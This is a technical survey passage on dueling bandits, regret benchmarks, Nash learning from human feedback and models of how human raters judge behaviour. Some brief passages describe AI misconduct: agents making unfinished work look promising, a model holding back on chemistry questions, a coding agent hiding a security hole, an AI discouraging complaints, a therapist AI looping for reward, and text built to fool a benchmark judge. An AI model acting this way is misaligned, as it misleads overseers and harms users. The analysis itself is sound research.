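Theorists call learning from such evidence a dueling bandit problem. In each round, the learner picks two options, $x_t$ and $y_t$, and finds out only which one won. Option $a$ beats option $b$ with probability $p(a,b)$, so $p(b,a) = 1 - p(a,b)$. An option beats a copy of itself with probability one-half.

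### Regret against a Condorcet winner

Most early work on the problem assumed a Condorcet winner, an option $a^*$ that beats every other option more than half the time. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, describes two ways of measuring regret against it:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{strong}} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\bigl[p(a^*,x_t)-\tfrac12\bigr]+\bigl[p(a^*,y_t)-\tfrac12\bigr]\Bigr),\\
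R_{\text{weak}} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Bigl(p(a^*,x_t)-\tfrac12,\;p(a^*,y_t)-\tfrac12\Bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time. A round with B and C adds 0.3 to strong regret and 0.1 to weak regret. A round with A and B adds 0.2 to strong regret but nothing to weak regret, because A is the best option. Weak regret is suitable if the user takes the better option and ignores the other. Strong regret is more suitable if a bad option does harm even next to a good one, as when poor results clutter a search page.

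Now change one number, so that C beats A 60 per cent of the time:

| Chance of winning | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 70% | 40% |
| B | 30% | | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner and both kinds of regret are undefined. Treating A as the winner anyway doesn't help, because a learner that always showed C would then have a strong regret of −0.2 per round.

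A group can have cyclic preferences even if all its members are consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank colours from best to worst. Ana ranks them red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The cycle in the table is slightly stronger than consistent people could produce. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of its three majority preferences, but the percentages imply that the average rater agrees with 2.1. At least one rater in ten must therefore have cyclic preferences, perhaps because they judge one pair on accuracy and another on style.

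In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) used simulated users to test how often a Condorcet winner exists among search-ranking methods. The probability fell rapidly as the number of methods grew. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) warn that an algorithm that relies on a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if there isn't one.

### Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners

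An option's Copeland score is the fraction of the other options that it beats. Zoghi and colleagues define regret as the amount by which the scores of the learner's two choices fall short of the highest score. In the example, each option beats one of the other two, so all three score 1/2 and every learner has zero regret.

An option's Borda score is its probability of beating another option picked at random. A and B both score 0.55, while C scores 0.40. The learner's regret is therefore 0.15 each time it shows C and zero when it shows A or B.

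Both scores depend on which options are on the list. Adding an exact copy of C, for example, raises B's Copeland score to 2/3, because B beats both copies, and lowers the scores of A and C to 1/3. B's Borda score rises to 0.63 and A's falls to 0.50. A learner that always shows A now has regret by both measures, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Dudík and colleagues propose a standard that copies don't affect. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over options that wins at least half the time, on average, against every single option. In the example, it picks A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/3. Against A, it wins with probability

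$$\tfrac12\times0.5+\tfrac16\times0.3+\tfrac13\times0.6=0.5,$$

and the result is also 0.5 against B and against C. If somebody adds a copy of C, the two copies can share C's probability of 1/3 between them, and the lottery does as well as before.

A von Neumann winner always exists. In a game where two players each pick an option and the player whose option wins the comparison gets a point, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player has an optimal lottery. The rules are the same for both players, so this lottery must win at least half the time against anything the other player does. Optimal lotteries also tend to involve few options. In over a million sets of comparisons between ranking methods, Dudík and colleagues never found one with more than five options, and most had one or three.

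To define regret, they replace the Condorcet winner in the formula for strong regret with the single challenger that would have done best against the learner's choices:

$$R_T=\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\bigl[p(b,x_t)-\tfrac12\bigr]+\bigl[p(b,y_t)-\tfrac12\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The table compares the three benchmarks, giving regret per option shown. A copy of C doesn't change the last column.

| The learner always shows | Copeland | Copeland with a copy of C | Borda | Borda with a copy of C | Best challenger |
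|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Draws from the lottery | 0 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0 |

A learner can keep its regret against the best challenger low by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. One copy picks $x_t$, the other picks $y_t$, and each gets a reward of 1 when its option wins. Suppose each copy has an external regret of at most $R$. Then for any challenger $b$,

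$$\sum_t p(x_t,y_t)\ge\sum_t p(b,y_t)-R,\qquad \sum_t p(y_t,x_t)\ge\sum_t p(b,x_t)-R.$$

Each win for one copy is a loss for the other, so the left-hand sides of the two inequalities add up to $T$. Adding the inequalities therefore shows that the learner's regret is at most $2R$. With a suitable bandit algorithm, this bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, even though the learner never finds a best option and there may not be one.

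### Whose preferences count

Choosing a benchmark amounts to choosing a voting rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red has the highest Borda score, although three people put blue first. If we remove green, blue has the highest score. The von Neumann winner is blue with certainty in both cases.

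Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this in favour of the lottery, because it respects the majority. But the two people who rank blue last then get it every time, while nobody ranks red last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options over those that a narrow majority strongly supports, and mention the usual criticism that this gives bland options an advantage. The Copeland rule ignores the size of a majority, so winning with 51 per cent counts as much as winning with 99.

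The von Neumann winner can also give a lot of weight to an option that does badly overall. In the cyclic example, C has the lowest Borda score and loses to B four times in five. The lottery still shows C a third of the time, because it is the only option that beats A.

### Preference games in language-model training

Developers usually train language models on preferences by first fitting a reward model, which gives every answer a number. Under the standard Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Numbers can't form a cycle, so the rewards can't reproduce a cycle in the preference data. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda scores.

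This makes copies a practical problem, because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In the cyclic example, sampling C in two wordings instead of one would make the reward model score B above A. The trained model's behaviour can therefore depend on how many paraphrases of each answer the developer sampled. Some developers replace split votes with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model, which produces the Copeland ranking instead.

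In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative without a reward model. Two policies compete for the higher win rate, where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers policy $\pi$'s answer to policy $\pi'$'s answer to the same prompt. At equilibrium, each wins at least half the time against any policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) equates such a policy with the von Neumann winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call it a "maximal lottery", a term from voting theory.

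Because the game is the same for both players, a model can train by competing with itself:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Estimate how often each answer would beat the policy's other answers, usually with a model that imitates human raters.
3. Make the answers with high win rates more likely, but keep the new policy close to the old one.
4. Go back to step 1.

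The textbook version of step 3 is mirror descent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

This update is Hedge, where each answer's payoff is its win rate against the current policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same update to models that generate images. In the cyclic example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first lowers the probability of C, which has the lowest win rate. A then becomes more common relative to B, and C's probability starts to rise again once A is more than three times as common as B. The policy may keep circling, but its average over many rounds approaches the lottery because Hedge has low regret.

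Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Munos and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, a version of mirror descent converges instead of cycling. However, the resulting policy is a compromise between winning comparisons and resembling the original model, so another policy may still beat it more than half the time. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) therefore measures the distance to equilibrium separately for the games with and without the penalty.

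Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested a practical self-play method, Direct Nash Optimization, on two small open models. After three rounds of training, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 32 to 45 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7 to 18 per cent for Mistral 7B. Mistral's answers also grew to more than five times their original length. GPT-4o rated the training answers, supplied examples of good ones and judged the final comparisons, so part of the improvement may reflect a preference for answers like its own.

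The method also departs from the theory in two ways. The theoretical guarantee is for a random mixture of the policies from every round, but developers keep only one of them. And GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 6 instead of comparing answers in pairs, and scores can't represent a cycle. The experiment therefore supports repeated training on a model's own answers, but it doesn't test whether the method handles cyclic preferences.

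Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, use a preference model that compares answers in pairs and leave the language model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, they sample 64 answers, compare every pair, calculate the von Neumann winner of the resulting table and draw an answer from that lottery. This raised the win rate against reference answers from 63 to 74 per cent on 100 summarisation prompts, and from 24 to 49 per cent on 100 prompts from a dataset of general instructions.

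### Demonstrating a flaw with one opponent

These win rates are against fixed opponents, so they don't show how close a policy is to equilibrium. The usual measure of that is the duality gap, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as the policy's regret:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\pi)-\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')=2\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\pi)-1.$$

The two expressions are equal because the opponent that beats $\pi$ most often is also the one that $\pi$ beats least often. The gap ranges from 0, when no opponent beats the policy more than half the time, to 1, when some opponent always beats it. A policy that always answers A has a gap of 0.2, because C beats it 60 per cent of the time.

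If any opponent has a win rate of $w$ against the policy, the gap is at least $2w-1$. As with other lower bounds on regret, an evaluator can use this to show that a policy is flawed without knowing the best policy. The opponent doesn't have to be good. C loses badly to B, but because it beats A, it shows that always answering A can be improved on.

In Tsai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o beat the trained Mistral model in about 81 per cent of comparisons without the length adjustment. Under the judge used in that experiment, Mistral's gap is therefore at least 0.63 if we allow any policy as an opponent. It may be smaller if we allow only policies that a model of Mistral's size could learn.

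Failing to find an opponent that beats a policy proves much less than finding one. A policy that always answers C wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with A, so an evaluator who tested it only against A would find no flaw. But B beats it 80 per cent of the time, so its gap is 0.6. With three possible answers, the evaluator can find the gap by testing against each one, because no lottery over answers does better than the best single answer, but no one can run all the tests when every possible text is an answer.

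Self-play training has a similar problem. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard self-play method can remain easy to beat for a very long time if it almost never samples the answer that would beat it. The number of samples it needs can grow exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy can have a 95 per cent chance of staying easy to beat throughout the first 900 million samples. This is a worst case, and the same method worked well in the paper's experiments with an even smaller penalty.

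Nan and colleagues' remedy is to search for opponents that expose the policy's weaknesses. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a simplified version of this method and tested it on the Arena-Hard benchmark. At their best settings, their method had a win rate of 55 per cent and standard self-play had 51. With the largest training steps, standard self-play fell to 18 per cent, below the untrained model's 36, while their method stayed at 55. But the training feedback came from a reward model, so this experiment doesn't test cyclic preferences either.

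Hosseini and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap under certain conditions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the preference model on pairs of answers from the original language model, and let $C$ be 1 divided by the probability of the rarest answer. With enough samples, their lottery has a gap of at most $3\varepsilon C$, and no method can guarantee less than about a third of $\varepsilon C$. With ten equally likely answers and an error of 0.01, the upper bound is 0.3. But if the language model gives some answer a probability of one in a billion, $C$ is at least a billion, and the bound exceeds 1 for any realistic error. So the theorem can't rule out a large gap for open-ended text.

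### Winning comparisons and serving people

The duality gap depends entirely on the raters' choices, so *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) goes too far when it says that a small gap provides a "formal certificate of approximate alignment". Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. If these are the only two answers, a policy that always gives the wrong one has a gap of zero.

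A flaw in the judge can also produce a large gap. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues submitted the same text in reply to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. They had designed the text to fool the judge, and it achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5 per cent. Taken at face value, this would give the GPT-4 model it competed with a gap of at least 0.73. An evaluator therefore needs to read the winning answers to check whether they reveal a flaw in the policy or in the judge.

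Comparisons record which answer is better but not how much is at stake. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice on one prompt in ten and is otherwise as good as any other. A safe version would win on those prompts and tie on the rest, for a win rate of 55 per cent, so the assistant's gap is at least 0.1. An assistant whose only fault was ugly formatting on a tenth of its answers could have the same gap. Calculating win rates separately for medical or security questions would help distinguish the two, provided the raters recognise dangerous advice.

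The same approach can detect a model that holds back. If an older version beats it 80 per cent of the time on chemistry questions, its gap on those questions is at least 0.6, whatever the best possible answers are. But the approach misses a security hole that a coding agent hides if raters can't find it, because code without the hole will only tie with the agent's code. A policy at equilibrium can also give a harmful answer regularly. If C in the cyclic example were a risky medical treatment, the von Neumann winner would still recommend it a third of the time, so a developer who wants to exclude it needs a separate rule.

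A reward model fitted to the same misled raters would also reward the wrong answers, so this problem is not unique to preference games. Preference games drop the assumption that a single scale of value explains people's choices, but they still assume that those choices show what is good for people. That assumption fails if the assistant changes what its raters like, as in the earlier example of flattery. It can also fail if raters judge each behaviour by how far it fell short of the best one available, rather than by its results.

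## Regret as a model of how people judge behaviour

So far, regret has been a score that an evaluator gives to an agent. It may also describe how people compare two pieces of behaviour. Developers who train agents on such comparisons need to assume something about how raters choose, because raters supply only their choices and the training algorithm has to infer the basis for them.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people prefer whichever behaviour was closer to optimal. The usual assumption is that they prefer whichever earned more reward while they were watching.

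### Two models of a rater

Raters usually compare segments, which are short runs of states and actions. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most an agent could earn on average from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the most it could earn after taking action $a$ there. The partial-return model and the regret model give different probabilities that a rater prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$:

$$\begin{aligned}
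P_{\text{return}} &= \Lambda\Bigl(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Bigr),\\
P_{\text{regret}} &= \Lambda\bigl(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)\bigr),\qquad \text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The logistic function $\Lambda(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent and a difference of 4 into 98 per cent. If chance plays no part, most of the terms in the sum cancel, and the regret of a segment from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

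$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Bigl[\sum_\sigma r+V^*(s_n)\Bigr].$$

Suppose an agent in a grid world loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. Two segments start six steps from the goal, where $V^*$ is −6, and last two steps, so each earns −2. In the first, the agent walks towards the goal and ends four steps away, so its regret is $-6-(-2-4)=0$. In the second, it walks away and ends eight steps from the goal, so its regret is $-6-(-2-8)=4$. A rater who judges by partial return has no preference between them, while one who judges by regret prefers the first 98 per cent of the time.

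The regret model also leaves out luck. An agent that buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high return but still has some regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

### What the choices can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments would reveal which policies are optimal. Only segments without a suboptimal action have zero regret, so these rank highest, and together they show the best actions in every state.

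If raters compare segments by partial return, the total reward in each segment, their choices may not reveal which policy is best. In the grid world, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes it from −1 to +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Yet the raters' choices between segments of equal length stay the same, because both totals rise by the same amount.

Gambles cause a different problem. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning 11. Raters who always choose the higher total rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss third. They would do the same if the win were only 9, although the risky action would then be a mistake. Raters who judge by regret prefer the risky action when the win is 11, even if they have just watched it lose, and would prefer the safe action if the win were 9.

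### The delivery game

To find out which model describes real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The raters learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten map. The van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a dollar or two on most steps. Each rater played a few rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 raters.

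The regret model predicted these choices better. Its average error on comparisons it had not been fitted to was 0.57, against 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These errors roughly correspond to giving the actual choice a probability of 57, 54 and 50 per cent. The state a segment ended in clearly mattered to people, but neither model explains most of what they did.

With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to policies that were always close to optimal, though the regret model's usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons purely to help the partial-return model, which without them did worse than a policy that acts at random.

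### What ordinary fine-tuning learns

Most developers still use the partial-return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if those developers' raters actually judge by regret.

The usual procedure gives each state-action pair a number $g(s,a)$ and adjusts these numbers until the segments that people prefer have the higher totals. $g$ approaches the reward if people judge by reward, and the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, if they judge by regret. The optimal advantage is the regret of a single action with its sign reversed. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

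Mistaking the exact advantage for a reward does little harm. An agent's highest possible total is zero, which it gets by taking the best action every time, so the optimal policies stay the same. Small errors in $g$ can do more damage. If the values of $g$ around some loop add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that treats them as rewards may repeat the loop forever. If they add up to less than zero around every loop, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should carry on.

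An agent can avoid both problems by taking the action with the highest $g$ in each state. In 1,080 runs with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues found 75 in which this method performed differently from treating $g$ as a reward. In 73 of those 75, the totals around loops correctly predicted which method would do better.

The argument also applies to chatbots. The developers of ChatGPT and Llama 2 fitted a score to people's comparisons of single replies, then trained the model to make each reply score highly without considering later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply can have benefits later in the conversation. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because a rater who judges by regret has already taken the later turns into account. The code is the same under either interpretation. But the evidence that people judge by regret comes from the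 delivery game, and neither paper tests how people compare chatbot replies.

### Raters who don't know the optimum

The regret model assumes that raters know $V^*$, or at least choose as if they did. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible when raters lack expertise. They designed the delivery game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, and the regret model still fitted better. But those raters could see the whole map, and the researchers had taught them what everything was worth. Someone reviewing a long mathematical proof or a large program has neither advantage.

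Suppose a reviewer compares two half-finished programs. The first uses an unfamiliar method that would lead to a result worth 10, but the reviewer expects a result worth only 4. The second uses a familiar method, which the reviewer correctly values at 7. A reviewer who judged by true regret would choose the first program 95 per cent of the time, but this reviewer chooses the second 95 per cent of the time. An algorithm that assumes the reviewer knows the optimum will rate the second method as better. An agent trained on many such comparisons can gain by making unfinished work look promising, whether or not it is.

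A comparison also reveals only the difference between two regrets. If an agent holds back equally in both segments, with a regret of 50 in each, the comparison comes out the same as if it had no regret in either. The proof that comparisons reveal the optimal policies avoids this problem only by assuming that raters see every possible segment, including the best ones. Where no optimum exists, $V^*$ may have no definite value, and the regret model also can't reproduce cyclic preferences.

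The training algorithm also needs $V^*$ for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximate it with the value of the best policy in a fixed set prepared in advance.

#### Contrastive and policy-labelled preference learning

Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the need for this calculation. Suppose the objective includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, with weight $\alpha$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

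$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

A developer can therefore replace $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, and make the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones, without estimating a reward or a value. But the derivation still assumes that the raters judged the segments against the true optimal policy.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that the optimal advantage is not really regret, because it assumes that the agent plays perfectly after the action. They replace $Q^*(s,a)$ with $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the value of the action if the agent continues with $\mu$, the policy that produced the segment. Each segment therefore needs a label that identifies its policy. Without labels, if a good move is followed by an expert's play in one segment and by a beginner's mistakes in another, the difference in outcome looks like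 luck.

They tested policy-labelled learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks. When the data came from a mixture of mediocre policies and each segment appeared in only one comparison, it succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 40 per cent for contrastive learning. A method that first learns a reward function reached 58 per cent and did better than policy-labelled learning on three tasks, though only slightly on two. The preferences came from a trained program that estimated regret, so the experiment shows that the method can work if raters judge by regret, but it doesn't test whether people judge that way.

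#### RePO

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt this idea to text. Their method, RePO, treats the question and the reasoning so far as the state $q$, and the next piece of the answer as the action $o$. Regret is then

$$V^*(q)-Q^\mu(q,o)=-\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}-D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;q,o)\right].$$

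Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $D$ measures how far $\mu$ departs from the optimal policy in the rest of the answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses only the first term. RePO estimates the second term from the rest of the recorded answer. If nobody knows which model wrote the answer, a simpler version of RePO assumes that its author would always have written exactly that text.

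The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. KTO is a rival method based on a different psychological theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains. The Arena-Hard column gives win rates, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers on mathematics tests.

| Method | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH | MATH500 | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 35.0 | 27.2 |
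| KTO | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 55.0 | 25.7 |
| RePO | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 42.5 | 22.4 |

KTO beats RePO in every column, so the paper's claim of consistent gains is too strong. RePO did better on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where it beat KTO on four of the five mathematics tests but lost on Arena-Hard. Its lead over DPO is also uncertain, because another table gives DPO's score on MATH as 63.7 instead of 56.7, which would reduce RePO's lead from nine points to two.

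These results provide little evidence about how people judge behaviour. Language models wrote the answers for the general training data, and in mathematics a correct solution always counted as better than an incorrect one. A method can train models well on such data even if its account of human raters is wrong.

#### SP3O

Policy-labelled learning and RePO both keep the optimal policy in the formula. They also add a demand on the rater, who now has to anticipate how the agent will actually continue. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, keep only that second demand. They point out that a rater may not know the optimal policy, and assume instead that people judge a segment by its reward plus a rough forecast of how the current agent will do afterwards:

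$$\text{score}(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L).$$

The segment has $L$ steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the forecast $\hat Q$ may be wrong by up to $\nu$.

A chess position shows how the models differ. Suppose perfect play from this position is worth 10 points, and the agent can make a sharp move or a quiet one. The sharp move is worth 10 with perfect play afterwards, but this agent usually blunders after it and averages 3. The quiet move is worth 6 with perfect play afterwards and 5 with the agent's own play. Neither move earns an immediate reward.

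| Rater's standard | Sharp move | Quiet move | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Regret, with perfect play afterwards | 0 | 4 | sharp |
| Regret, with the agent's own play afterwards | 7 | 5 | quiet |
| SP3O's score | 3 | 5 | quiet |

The last two standards always agree about single moves from the same position, because the value of perfect play cancels. SP3O therefore loses little by leaving that value out when comparing such moves. But both standards penalise a good move that the agent can't yet follow up, so the preferences go out of date as the agent improves, and SP3O has to collect new ones throughout training.

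Assmus and colleagues also show how the length of a segment affects accuracy. If raters can watch $N$ steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the agent's policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

Longer segments leave less for the rater to forecast, but there are fewer of them. One example has rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a forecast error of up to 10 and a million steps. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 10.2 for segments of one step, 4.1 for 200 steps and 6.1 for 1,000.

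In three robot simulations, SP3O beat the competing methods on the longest runs with at least one segment length. The simulated raters' forecasts were the rewards the agent went on to earn in that run, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when raters forecast badly.

#### Changing the raters

Another option is to change how people judge. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can compare either decisions or outcomes, and that training or a different rating interface could push them towards one or the other. In a 2023 paper, they call for research on ways to make raters follow a chosen model.

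In the delivery game, a researcher could show raters the regret of every segment because a computer can find the best route. When the optimal behaviour is unknown, the researcher can't calculate the correct regret to show them. Training could still teach raters to look beyond the immediate reward, but their forecasts would be no better than their own knowledge or the trainer's.

### Means treated as ends

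Knox and colleagues' 2023 result is fairly reassuring about using the wrong model of raters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a similar mistake can be disastrous. People often choose something because of what it leads to. If an algorithm treats such a choice as evidence of immediate reward, it will assign reward to the means as well as the end.

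Their example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the common state rarely succeeds, but when it does, it reaches a stepping stone. It can stay there or move on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. Suppose each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in fifteen, and the goal is worth 20 points. The last column gives each state's value, which is how much more future reward an optimal agent would get from being there than from being in the common state.

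| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent that always moves on earns about 1.1 points per step. One that stays on the stepping stone loses a point per step, which is the worst possible result.

Now suppose raters compare single steps from the same state, and judge each by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on partial return will learn the value column, up to a constant, and treat it as the reward. Under this learned reward, staying on the stepping stone earns 16.8 per step, while going round the circuit averages 2.1. The trained agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever. Its regret is zero under the learned reward and 2.1 per step under the true one.

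A small error in the learned reward can make the agent stop at the stepping stone. With these numbers, a mixture of 87 per cent true reward and 13 per cent value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

This seems to contradict the finding that an agent can safely treat the optimal advantage as a reward. The two papers' assumptions about raters predict the same choices when both segments start in the same state and nothing is random. The results differ because the advantage compares an action with the best alternative, while value scores the state itself. Staying on the stepping stone has an advantage of −2.1 because moving on would be better, so an agent that maximises the exact advantage doesn't stop there.

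The theorems cover only this small example, and a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But the same pattern has occurred in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professional therapists first ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that has learned to value the first step could repeat it forever, because curing the patient would end the reward.

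### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that people know roughly what they want and how to get it. But someone new to a streaming service may spend weeks finding out which films they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an assistant can infer by watching such a person.

The first assumption is only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss from bad choices goes to zero. An assistant can then work out the person's favourite by assuming that they like only what they chose last. If it acts on this, it repeats the person's choice from the previous round. With rewards between 0 and 1, the assistant's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's regret.

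An assistant can't reliably learn someone's preferences just from knowing that their behaviour has no regret. Someone who watches a thriller every night has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but also if all genres are equally good. The assistant therefore can't tell what to recommend when the thrillers run out.

People who make mistakes in a regular way reveal more. A Boltzmann learner chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is their current estimate of its reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently they pick the option they rate highest. Suppose such a learner ends up choosing thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent. If $\beta$ is 1, thrillers are worth $\ln 2\approx0.69$ more than comedies, and comedies are worth $\ln 3\approx1.10$ more than documentaries. Abdel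 Sadek and colleagues prove that differences calculated this way approach the true ones if the learner's own estimates approach the true rewards fast enough and the learner keeps choosing every option from time to time. The assistant also has to know $\beta$, because if it is 2 instead of 1, both differences are half as large.

### Expressed regret as evidence

People also say when they regret something. Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Normative assumptions* that this could help with a problem from the first section, that behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function. An observer has to add an assumption, and one candidate is that expressions of regret reveal what people really want. Regret here means the everyday emotion, with no formula or comparator.

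In Armstrong's example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. They may prefer the sword, or they may prefer the iPhone and have some reason to say the opposite. The assumption rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't rule out that they prefer the sword and try to lie about it but fail. If the same person also regularly tries to get swords, the simplest explanation is that they want swords and act rationally.

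Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the situation. People thank relatives for presents they dislike, and a commenter on the post points out that someone who regrets every choice reveals nothing. People may also regret a sensible bet because it lost, though Knox and colleagues' regret model would count it as a good decision. Armstrong suggests asking people when their expressions of regret are genuine, but a later reply under the post says newer ones have mostly superseded it.

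Armstrong also warns that an AI system that relied on this assumption alone might minimise regret by discouraging complaints or by keeping people from finding out what they had missed.

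## Regret against a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

A no-regret learner's average loss goes to zero, but this limits only the sum of its losses, not their timing or individual size. Hedge's regret over 1,000 rounds with ten actions is at most about 34 if it can lose no more than 1 point per round. If it loses 1,000 points in a disaster, the limit rises to about 34,000, which allows 34 disasters.

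Most learners' guarantees also depend on trying every action. EXP3 sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes, so it can discover that an action is harmful only by taking it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning usually assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable. The second assumption suits a simulated robot that developers can reset, but not an AI system that treats patients.

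### When the remaining errors occur

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed training each AI system under the supervision of many copies of the previous one, and his argument relied partly on regret bounds. In an online discussion of his research agenda, a commenter objected that these bounds do not restrict when errors occur, so an agent whose regret is 1,000 below its proven limit could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding it.

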